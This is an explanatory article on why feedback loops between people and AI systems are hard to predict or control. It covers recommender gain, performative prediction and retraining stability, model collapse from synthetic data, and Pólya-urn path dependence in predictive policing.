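# Why feedback loops make the long-term behaviour of human-AI systems hard to predict or control

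## What is a feedback loop between people and AI?

A feedback loop, or closed loop, occurs when a system's output affects its later input. People and AI form such a loop when an AI system learns from what people do and its output then changes what they do. Researchers have looked most closely at recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs, products or posts a user sees. Navigation apps, credit-scoring models and chatbots that learn from their users' ratings also form loops.

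### One round of a video recommender

YouTube says its recommendations drive more viewing on the platform than channel subscriptions or searches do. It also says its recommendation system learns every day from over 80 billion signals, such as clicks, watch time, likes and survey answers. The home page relies mainly on watch history, according to YouTube's help page.

Suppose a viewer has recently watched a few cooking videos. A model scores each candidate video by how much she will probably like it, and her home page shows the highest-scoring ones, several of them about cooking. She clicks on a cooking video. She might have preferred a documentary about bridges, but it wasn't on the page. The system logs her click and how long she watched. The next time the model is trained, its scores are fitted to that log, so cooking videos score higher and her next home page has more of them. The log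 is partly a record of her taste and partly a record of what the model showed her.

Google engineers Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a loop of this sort in the live system, which they describe in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*. Viewers rate familiar videos higher, so the model predicts higher ratings for them and the suggestions become repetitive. The engineers' correction divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos of the same familiarity. YouTube has launched it, and in the launch tests familiar content took a smaller share of watch time while total watch time held steady. These tests cover only the early rounds, so they cannot show how the loop will behave after years of retraining.

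The AI's side of the loop can respond to small differences in user behaviour. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) ran scripted viewing sessions on YouTube's short-video feed and found that differences in watch time of 3 to 60 seconds produced large, lasting shifts in the videos recommended next. Trending videos or the time of day may explain some of those shifts. Because the viewer was a script, the experiment doesn't show how a person would have responded to the new recommendations.

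### The simplest loop, and why a gain near 1 is trouble

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that, together with its rules, determine what happens next. For the recommender, it includes at least the model's parameters, the viewer's tastes and the catalogue of videos. Clicks alone are not enough, because a bored viewer and a delighted one can click on the same videos this week and behave quite differently next week.

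A loop is open if the cycle is broken at any point. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) contrasts an open-loop controller, which makes a plan and executes it, with a closed-loop controller, which acts on the difference between the actual and the desired result. Retraining a model leaves the loop open if the new data arrive regardless of the model's decisions (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*). A lender's model closes the loop because the lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to.

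Now let x(t) be the share of cooking videos on the home page in round t, and suppose that

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + c.

Here c is a constant push from outside the loop, and g is the *loop gain*: the factor, sign included, by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small deviation. A *fixed point* is a state that the loop reproduces exactly. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives x* = c/(1 − g), provided g is not 1. Write d(t) for the distance from that point, and the constant drops out:

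d(t+1) = g·d(t), and so d(t) = gᵗ·d(0).

The fixed point is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, which happens exactly when g lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the fixed point is 20% and a visiting nephew's viewing raises the share to 25%. The numbers below are invented, with c chosen each time to keep the fixed point at 20%.

| Gain g | Constant c (points) | Share after 1 round | Share after 20 rounds | Size of the deviation after 20 rounds |
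|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 22.5% | 20.0% | about a millionth of the original |
| 0.95 | 1 | 24.75% | 21.8% | 36% |
| 1.05 | −1 | 25.25% | 33.3% | 265% |
| −1.05 | 41 | 14.75% | 33.3% | 265% |

With a gain of 0.5, the effect of the nephew's visit soon fades. With 0.95, more than a third of it remains after 20 rounds, and with 1.05 it has more than doubled by then, to 33.3%. A gain of −1.05 leads to the same value in round 20, but each round overshoots to the other side, starting with 14.75% and 25.5% and reaching 7.4% in round 19. Anyone who checked only the even-numbered rounds would see smooth growth.

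After one round, the deviations under gains of 0.95 and 1.05 differ by half a percentage point, which is too small for ordinary measurements of a person's viewing to detect. After 100 rounds, the first loop retains 0.6% of the original deviation, while the second has multiplied it by about 130. A small error in estimating a gain near 1 can therefore change the long-run forecast from a deviation that fades to one that takes over. The same error hardly matters when the gain is around 0.5, because the deviation is practically gone within 20 rounds whether the gain is 0.45 or 0.55.

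The gain is also hard to estimate because it is the product of how strongly people's behaviour responds to the suggestions and how strongly the next suggestions respond to that behaviour. If both factors are truly 0.98, the gain is 0.96 and the loop settles. Overestimating each by 5% gives a calculated gain of 1.06, which wrongly implies that the loop won't settle. Even when the gain is below 1, small changes in it can move the fixed point considerably. If c is one percentage point, raising g from 0.95 to 0.96 moves the fixed point from 20% to 25%.

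No share can exceed 100%, so a real loop with a gain above 1 cannot keep growing at the same rate for long. Its gain changes with its state, and the loop may settle at a new level, oscillate indefinitely, or vary in the bounded but unpredictable way that mathematicians call chaos.

*Positive* feedback means a gain above zero, so that a deviation comes back with the same sign, and *negative* feedback means a gain below zero. The words don't mean good and bad, though Pagan and colleagues complain that writers on machine learning often use "negative feedback loop" for a loop with bad results. The sign alone also doesn't determine whether a loop is stable. The loop with gain 0.5 is linear and has positive feedback, yet it settles quickly. Pagan and colleagues write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, which is true when the feedback sets a quantity's rate of change,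 because any positive coefficient then means growth. Here the feedback sets the next level, so the threshold is 1. For practical purposes, they prefer to ask whether a loop converges and to what, which seems the better question.

### What comes back round

A feedback loop between people and AI can run through the training data, users' beliefs and habits, the surrounding world, or the decisions of the people who build or regulate the system. Most real cases involve several of these.

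The most direct feedback loops run through training data. A policing model receives data only on crimes recorded where officers patrol, and text from language models ends up in the training sets of later language models. The second case can lead to model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. A feedback loop can also change which people remain to supply data. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in the item that the platform recommends. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 members to 89, and it stayed at that size.

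People's beliefs and habits can also shift. In another of these simulations, each recommendation pulled a user's interest towards the recommended content, and the population split as high initial interest rose and low initial interest fell. The split follows from the assumed pull, and the simulation doesn't measure how strong that pull is in real viewers. Some people respond deliberately. A student who knows how a college selects applicants may study harder or just train for the test, but only studying harder changes what the college wants to know about. Chatbots have a similar loop, since human ratings shape the next model, whose answers influence later ratings.

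A feedback loop runs through the outside world when the system's output changes the facts it will later measure. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways into the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. This kind of routing tends to produce negative feedback, because a recommended route fills up, its travel time rises, and the app sends the next drivers elsewhere. Lending can produce positive feedback. When a lender predicts a default and charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, the higher rate makes the default more likely.

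The slowest loop includes the system's developers. YouTube's developers noticed in 2011 that a click did not mean that anyone had watched the video. In 2012 they added watch time to the signals, and views immediately dropped by 20%. They demoted sensational tabloid material in 2015, and in 2019 they began to demote "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the site's rules. The developers made each change in response to an effect of the earlier system, and each change altered the data for the next one. Regulators can join this loop if they can see the effects. An equation for the recommender that leaves out its developers will therefore eventually make wrong predictions, even if it fits last year's clicks well.

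Feedback loops can also correct errors. In a third simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the loop removed the error because each recommendation provided new, accurate evidence about what those users liked.

### Human-AI coevolution and its missing data

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) give the broadest account of these loops in *Human-AI coevolution*. They define human-AI coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, and they propose a field between AI research and the science of complex systems to study it.

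Technology has always shaped its users, but Pedreschi and colleagues argue that AI recommenders have magnified five aspects of this influence at once. Recommenders are now pervasive, appearing on nearly every online platform. They are persuasive, because detailed personal data make the suggestions fit. Their suggestions and people's choices leave a lasting trace, unlike the choices of people reading a printed newspaper. Retraining needs little or no human oversight, so the loop repeats quickly. The number of interactions between users and items also makes the whole system far more complex. Their argument is based on the design of the systems, and they do not quantify any of the five. In the simple loop, speed affects how soon 20 rounds have passed, traceability affects how closely the model follows behaviour, and persuasiveness affects how closely behaviour follows the model.

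To measure the gain, a researcher would need to know, for each round, what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the company retrained the model on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues find that existing datasets typically hold only the users' choices, not the recommendations that preceded them, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. From choices alone, a researcher cannot tell whether users chose cooking content because they like cooking or because the home page was full of it. Companies own most of the data. The European Union's Digital Services Act might give vetted researchers access to some of it, but Pedreschi and colleagues were unsure how that access would work. *Social Physics* (2026) also points out that systems on this scale often leave no untreated group for comparison.

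Simulations fill the gap for now. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. Simulated users then chose from a recommender's list with a fixed probability and on their own otherwise, and the recommender was retrained at intervals. At the end of the runs, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to consume a wider variety of things. But when the researchers held that probability fixed and tracked users over successive rounds, each user's variety fell, for every recommender and in both datasets. The model's assumptions may account for part of this narrowing, because even its "independent" choices favour popular items and the user's own past choices. Even so, the simulation shows that comparing users at one moment can suggest the opposite of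 what happens to any of them over time.

### Predicting a system and controlling it

A system can be controlled even when its behaviour is hard to forecast. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. It compares the measured temperature with the set one and switches the heating on or off, without needing to detect whether the sun, an open window or a crowd of guests caused the difference. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, lists this among the main uses of feedback, since correcting a measured error keeps a system on course even when its parameters change.

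In the simple loop, suppose the operator measures the share of cooking videos each round and pushes it back by half of its distance from 20%. A gain of 1.05 becomes 1.05 − 0.5 = 0.55, so the loop settles instead of running away. If the true gain were 0.95, it would become 0.45, and the loop would also settle. The operator therefore doesn't need to know whether the original gain was above or below 1, which was the uncertainty that ruined the forecast. But if the operator pushes back by 2.1 times the distance, the gain of 1.05 becomes −1.05, and the correction itself causes growing swings.

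The designer of a control system has to know how the thing it controls will respond. The online essay *Without models* used the thermostat to argue that control requires no model of the thing controlled. Several commenters objected that a thermostat works only because its designer had such a model. Richard Kennaway, who wrote the essay, agreed about the designer but replied that the finished thermostat contains no model and only follows its rule. Both points are right, and the objection is the one that matters for AI. Whoever installs a thermostat must know that the heater warms the room and is strong enough for the winter. Similarly, the designer of a recommender with a billion users must know how people respond to a change in their suggestions, and how strongly, which is what the missing data would show.

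A controller also keeps only the quantity it measures steady. If a candle is next to the thermostat, the heating will switch off early, so the thermostat stays at 20 degrees while the room goes cold. Similarly, a recommender that trains on clicks can keep clicks high while its viewers grow less satisfied.

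## When does an AI system retrained on its own effects settle down?

When a deployed model changes how people behave, its training data go out of date. Developers usually respond by retraining it on newer data, and the new model changes behaviour again. Whether this cycle settles depends on its gain, as in the simple loop. But a real model has many parameters instead of a single number, the share of cooking videos, and its developers don't know in advance how people will respond to each setting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which retraining still settles.

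### Predictions that change their own target

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcome it is about, like the lender's forecast of a default. Perdomo and colleagues describe the human side of the loop with a *distribution map*, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people are living with that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Retraining then means

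θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ(t)).

Each model is the best one for the data its predecessor produced. The way a model affects the data is assumed never to change, so deploying the same model again must produce the same data. This assumption excludes viewers whose tastes have shifted because of last year's recommendations.

A fixed point of this process is a model that is best for the data it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. Retraining it gives the same model back, but retraining from a nearby model need not lead to it, so the term is slightly misleading. It also need not be *performatively optimal*, their term for the one that does best when every model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

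They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin carries a visible mark X, either +1 or −1, and its chance of heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

The number μ is the bias that the coin has anyway, and ε is the strength with which the prediction pulls the outcome along. The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θX and aims for the smallest squared error. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Under model θ(t), the real chance of heads has a slope of 0.2 + 0.2·θ(t), and retraining copies that slope:

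θ(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.2·θ(t).

This is the simple loop with a gain of 0.2. Starting from 0, it goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. At that value, the model predicts heads 75% of the time for a coin marked +1, and the coin does come up heads that often.

The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. It predicts an 83% chance of heads for a coin that comes up heads 77% of the time, yet its average squared error is 0.1833, against 0.1875 for the stable model. Exaggerating lowers the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining won't stay at this model, since the next round moves θ from 0.33 back to 0.27. That may be for the best, because if the model forecast loan defaults instead of coin flips, the optimal model could be one that pushes doubtful borrowers into default, where their outcomes are easier to predict.

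### When retraining converges

The theorem compares how strongly the data react to the model with how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. The sensitivity ε limits the reaction, so that if two models are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most ε·r apart. This second distance is the "earth mover's distance", the least effort it takes to reshape one heap of probability into the other. The curvature γ is the minimum rate at which the loss bends upwards as the model's parameters θ change. The smoothness L is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.

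Suppose two companies start with different models of the same population and each retrains once. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the new models are at most εL/γ times as far apart as the old ones. If that ratio is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining approaches it geometrically from any starting point. The ratio is an upper bound on the size of the loop gain. Greater curvature (a larger γ) helps retraining settle because a small shift in the data can move the minimum of a shallow loss much further than that of a sharply curved one.

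If the loss has no curvature, retraining may never settle, even when the model has very little influence on outcomes. Suppose the loss is y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is ε·θ(t). The loss is then a sloping straight line with its minimum at one end of the range, so retraining jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, however small ε is. The model θ = 0 is performatively stable, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there. Perdomo and colleagues also construct examples where retraining fails to converge for losses that aren't smooth and for any sensitivity at or above γ/L.

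If the distribution map has a jump, there may be no stable model at all. Suppose a model predicts one number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining with squared error then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin's public schools, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Doctors who treat every patient above a certain predicted risk create the same kind of jump.

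A stable model, when one exists, can still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Mε/γ of each other, where M limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound keeps the two close when ε is small, but it guarantees little when ε is larger. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases the stable model has the highest loss of all the models one could have deployed.

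### Strong influence and Hardt's recursion

A platform's influence on what people click is rarely faint. Moritz Hardt, one of the four authors of *Performative Prediction*, took up the case of strong influence in July 2026. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that the average outcome has a part that depends on the model and a part that doesn't:

average outcome = α·f* + β·f(t).

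Here f(t) is the current model's prediction, f* is the *stable signal*, and α (above zero) and β are their weights. In his example, the model predicts a video's watch time. The stable signal might be the video's quality, and the prediction affects watch time because the platform shows videos with high predicted watch time more prominently.

The developers now fit the next model by least squares, with a penalty δ on large predictions. For a video with average watch time m, they choose the prediction a that minimises

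(a − m)² + δa².

Setting the derivative, 2(a − m) + 2δa, to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ). With m = α·f* + β·f(t), this becomes Hardt's recursion:

f(t+1) = (α·f* + β·f(t)) / (1 + δ).

This is the simple loop again, with a gain of β/(1 + δ). It settles when |β| is below 1 + δ, and its fixed point is α·f*/(1 + δ − β). The table shows its predictions as multiples of f*, starting from a first model that predicts zero, with α = 0.1 and no penalty.

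| β | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.66 | 4.34 | 5 |
| 1.02 | 0.52 | 2.43 | 31.2 | nowhere |

After five rounds, the four loops look similar. Raising β by about 3%, from 0.95 to 0.98, moves the fixed point from 2 to 5. Raising it another 4% makes the loop diverge.

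Developers normally use a penalty on large predictions, known as *regularisation*, to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training data. Hardt shows that it can also stabilise the loop. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, deviations grow by 20% a round. A penalty of δ = 0.5 lowers the gain to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and the loop settles at 0.1/(1.5 − 1.2), which is a third of f*. But the average watch time is then 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.33 = 0.5 times f*, so the model permanently underestimates every video by a third. Developers who noticed this error and removed the penalty to correct it would make the loop unstable again.

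We can also measure the loop's gain from successive models. Under the recursion, each change in the predictions is β/(1 + δ) times the change before it, so we can work out β from three successive models. Hardt suggests then jumping straight to the fixed point. This works with exact data, but when the gain is near 1, a small error in the measured ratio causes a large error in the estimated fixed point. For example, if the true ratio is 0.98 and the fixed point is 5, a measured ratio of 0.97 gives an estimate of 3.3, and a measured ratio of 0.99 gives 10. Hardt adds that the method fails if people's responses drift between rounds.

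### How much a stable signal guarantees

Hardt's main result is that if there is any stable signal, suitably penalised retraining converges to its *direction*, however large β is. Every prediction ends up as its f* value multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking is right even though the absolute numbers may be far off. In his illustration, a click depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, and repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

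A second method, for rankings, is to rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. The predictions then turn towards the signal however strong the positive feedback is, and each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between prediction and signal by at most β/(α + β). With β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a ranking that starts at right angles to quality, and so is unrelated to it, is within 14 degrees of it after 20 rounds.

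A feedback loop therefore need not amplify the first model's errors, contrary to a common worry, but the ranking is guaranteed to be right only if β is the same for every video. Suppose a careful documentary has quality 1 and β = 0.5, while a sensational clip has quality 0.8 and β = 0.9 because its prominent placement brings it many idle clicks. With α = 0.1 and no penalty, the documentary settles at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the clip at 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, so the loop converges to the wrong order. Hardt gives the general formula for uneven β and says that its result need not match f*. A large penalty δ brings the two denominators closer in ratio, and here any δ above 1.5 restores the right order, but the developers would need to know both values of β to work out that threshold.

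The proof also requires that every video keep appearing in the data, even if only rarely. Changes in how often people see a video do no harm, because the best prediction for each video depends only on that video's own average. But if nobody sees a video, it has no average, and retraining on clicks can't reveal whether people would like it.

Mathematically, f* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Hardt suggests interpreting it as intrinsic quality, which may be right for some data. For watch time, it could equally be the pull of a cliffhanger or the appeal of a public quarrel. Retraining would then converge just as fast, but to an accurate ranking of videos by how well they hold the attention of people who would rather be doing something else.

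### Mixtures of models and the number of deployments

Farina and Perdomo drop all assumptions about how people respond. They consider online algorithms, which choose a model in each round, observe its loss and adjust. An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks towards zero, as it does for versions of gradient descent.

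Suppose such an algorithm has deployed T models, and the operator picks one of them at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is performatively stable up to an error of regret/T, meaning that no fixed alternative would have an average loss lower by more than regret/T on the data the mixture produces. The proof uses an older result that no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who chooses the data after seeing the model. People who react to a model are no harder to handle than that opponent.

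The prediction problem that went 1, 0, 1, 0 shows the effect. If the developers start from 0 and retrain on all the data so far instead of just the latest batch, the models are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and so on. The old data dampen the swings, so the models converge to 1/2, which is also the optimal model.

Randomising over a mixture of models also avoids a computational difficulty that arises when influence is strong. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once εL/γ is well above 1, finding a *single* stable model is PPAD-hard. Computer scientists know no efficient method for PPAD-hard problems, which include computing the equilibria of general games.

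Farina and Perdomo offer their theorem to explain why common training methods don't produce runaway loops. But low loss alone doesn't rule out a runaway loop, because a model can have low regret on data that the loop has distorted. The theorem also assumes bounded losses, which in practice often means bounded predictions. If predictions in Hardt's recursion are capped at 10 and β is 1.02, retraining drives the prediction for every video with quality above zero up to the cap and holds it there. The resulting model is performatively stable, but it can no longer rank those videos because their predictions are all the same.

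Each new model is also an experiment on real people, and a company can run only a limited number of these. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give the example of a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replaces its model only a few dozen times a year. Their procedure uses each deployment to rule out part of the space of possible models. It finds a mixture of models within η of stability after roughly d·log(1/η) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. They prove that for small η, no method can do much better in the worst case.

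For a scoring rule with 10 parameters and η = 0.001, d·log(1/η) is about 70 deployments, ignoring constant factors, or about two years at three deployments a month. An online algorithm whose error falls like 1/√T would need about a million deployments. With a million parameters, the procedure loses this advantage because d·log(1/η) is also in the millions. It therefore suits credit scores better than large neural networks. If εL/γ is at most 1, the operator can also average the parameters of the resulting mixture and deploy one stable model instead of many.

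### Model collapse, a loop with nothing to hold it

Model collapse comes from a similar feedback loop, in which models learn from their predecessors' output. The collapse is easiest to see in a bell curve.

Start with a normal distribution of variance 1. Draw 100 samples from it, and fit a new bell curve to their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Then draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 99/100 of the variance of the curve they came from. The average variance v therefore follows

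v(t+1) = 0.99·v(t), and so v(100) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In the simple loop with a gain of 0.99, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. Because this loop has no constant input from outside, its fixed point is zero variance, where the model produces the same output every time.

Most runs do worse than that average. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) models each round as multiplication by a random factor. Under repeated multiplication, a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. The median run keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 generations. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias and keeps the average variance at 1 forever. But each run's variance still shrinks to zero with probability one, and the median run has about 0.004% left after 1,000 generations. *A Probabilistic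 Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns against judging collapse by averages over many hypothetical runs, since developers only train a limited number of generations.

The shrinkage is slow when samples are plentiful. Suresh and colleagues find that collapse takes roughly as many generations as there are samples per generation, so with a million samples, 100 generations remove about 0.01% of the average variance. Rare words disappear first. A word that occurs λ times in the original corpus survives k generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). Over 10 generations, this guaranteed minimum is 99% for a word that occurred 50 times but only about 10% for a word that occurred once. These results are for simple distributions fitted almost perfectly, and neural networks make other errors as well.

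Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the name "model collapse" widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. With none of the original text kept, later models predicted real text worse and began to produce sequences that the first model would never have produced. The abstract describes "irreversible defects". But the degradation was minor in a second set of runs, where each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, which suggests keeping some original data as a remedy.

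### Keeping old data and adding real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web doesn't replace the old text. It piles up beside it. They worked out the difference for linear regression. Every generation adds a fresh dose of noise, and if each dataset replaces the last, the doses add up: after n generations the error is n times the first generation's error, E. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise moves the fitted parameters 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error, so the total is

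E·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds E·π²/6, or about 1.64·E.

After 100 generations, the error is 100·E under replacement and 1.63·E under accumulation. Dataset size explains only part of this difference. If each generation trains only on synthetic data from the latest model, but the dataset grows as fast as it does under accumulation, the error is about 5.2·E after 100 generations and keeps growing logarithmically. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression the error under replacement diverges with probability one, not just on average.

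Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. Replacement made the models steadily worse, while accumulation kept their error the same or lowered it. For an image model trained on faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the faces it generated in later rounds lost details such as glasses.

Adding fresh real data in each round keeps pulling the model back toward the real distribution, which nothing did in the bell-curve loop. Hardt considers a language model whose next training set is a share λ of its own output and a share 1 − λ of text from a fixed real distribution. With unlimited data, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by λ. Even when 90% of the text is synthetic, only about 12% of the original distance remains after 20 rounds. With limited data, sampling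 noise makes the recovery slightly incomplete. If 10 of every 100 samples in the bell-curve loop come fresh from the original distribution, the average variance settles at about 95% of its original value instead of falling to zero.

Keeping all past data while adding some real data each round corrects errors slowly, because the old mistakes stay in the archive too. Hardt calculates that if a tenth of each round's additions are real, the initial error shrinks only like t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) find a similar rate for a much wider class of models. They prove that the error falls at the rate set by the share of real data or the rate at which the model would learn from clean data, whichever is slower. They also prove that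 if the real data come from a biased source and nobody corrects the bias, the loop converges just as reliably to the biased distribution.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as generally irreversible and say that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. The claim that collapse is irreversible holds for a loop that has lost its real data. According to Hardt's equation, a model that keeps receiving real data recovers from any starting point, including a collapsed one.

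The second claim is harder to settle. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, cite theoretical work in which degradation persists even though a constant fraction of the data is real. Results on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are mixed. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that truncation error, which comes from stopping that process at a finite point, is enough by itself to make the model drift from the true distribution. But in an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a 90% share of fresh data kept the distribution stable throughout.

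The simple loop suggests how both can be true. If each round adds a new error e and carries over a fraction λ of the old error, where λ is the synthetic share of the data, the model drifts until its total error settles near e/(1 − λ). That limit is about 1.1 times e when 10% of the data are synthetic, 10 times e at 90%, and 100 times e at 99%.

Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as error much larger than the same amount of real data would have given. In the regression example, 100 generations' worth of real data would reduce the error to about E/100, while accumulated synthetic data leave it at 1.63·E. That result avoids collapse under the first definition but seems to count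 as collapse under the second. Wu and colleagues also extend the theory to models that train on each other's outputs, where the outcome depends on whether each model has at least an indirect path to a reliable source.

Developers can measure the loss of variety as it happens. Gu and colleagues convert a model's outputs into vectors and compute a determinant that falls towards zero as the vectors become more similar. Their method needs only the outputs, so outsiders could apply it to a system whose parameters they can't inspect.

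All these remedies depend on having data that the model hasn't shaped. Wang and colleagues point out that synthetic text is often hard to recognise, so a developer may not know the share λ. Human writers may also pick up phrases from the chatbots they use. If their new text has moved a fraction κ of the way towards the model's output, the gain rises from λ to λ + (1 − λ)κ. For example, if half the data is synthetic and κ = 0.2, the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The loop then returns to the real distribution more slowly, but it still returns as long as people would write in their old way without the chatbots' influence. If using chatbots also changes how people would write without them, the real distribution moves with the model, and the theorems no longer determine where the loop will end.

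## Why can identical starting points lead to different outcomes?

Some loops settle every time they run, but chance decides where. Two copies with the same rules and the same starting state can then end up far apart, and even a perfect measurement of that state wouldn't tell anyone which copy will end where. This is *path dependence*: the final outcome depends on chance events early in the process. (Chaos, in which tiny differences grow under fixed rules, needs no chance at all.)

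### The Pólya urn

The standard example is Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The feedback is positive because drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

The first ball drawn is equally likely to be red or black, and afterwards red makes up either 2/3 or 1/3 of the urn. If the first ball was red, the second is red with probability 2/3, so the probability of drawing two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks are just as likely, which leaves a probability of 1/3 for one ball of each colour. After any number of draws, all the possible shares of red are equally likely.

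| Number of draws | Possible shares of red | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/12, 2/12, and so on up to 11/12 | 1/11 |

Each sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever order the reds come in, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), so every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of red settles at a value that, before the first draw, was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%.

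In terms of the simple loop, the gain is exactly 1. If red has 60% of the urn, its average share after the next draw is also 60%, so on average the share moves neither towards half nor away from it. The share still settles because each new ball makes up a smaller fraction of the urn than the one before. The first draw moves the share by 17 percentage points and the hundredth by less than one.

For the same reason, early draws influence the result most. The first n draws account for n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share, which is a third for the first draw, half for the first two and 83% for the first ten. A forecaster who knows only the starting state can't usefully predict the outcome. If the urn is evenly split after 100 draws, the forecaster can predict a final share of 50%, with a standard deviation of only 5 points.

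The outcome also becomes harder to change as the urn fills. Adding one red ball at the start, when the urn holds one ball of each colour, raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%. Adding one when the urn holds 50 of each raises it only to 50.5%.

### Patrols that record crime where they go

In the 2010s, police departments in the United States began to use software that forecast crime from past records. The Los Angeles police used one of these programs, PredPol. Crimes enter the records when residents report them or patrols discover them, and patrols discover crime only where they are sent. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the resulting feedback loop with an urn.

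Their simplest version has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each ball in the urn is a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day, the officer visits the district whose colour is drawn. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Otherwise, the urn stays the same.

When both districts have the same crime rate, this process is Pólya's urn running more slowly. If each district starts with one record, the share of crime attributed to A can settle anywhere, although the true share is half. Starting with more records makes the result less random but no more accurate, because the share stays close to its initial value. Two districts with equal crime but 609 and 379 old records would settle near 62% and 38%, even if the gap existed only because the police used to patrol the first district more.

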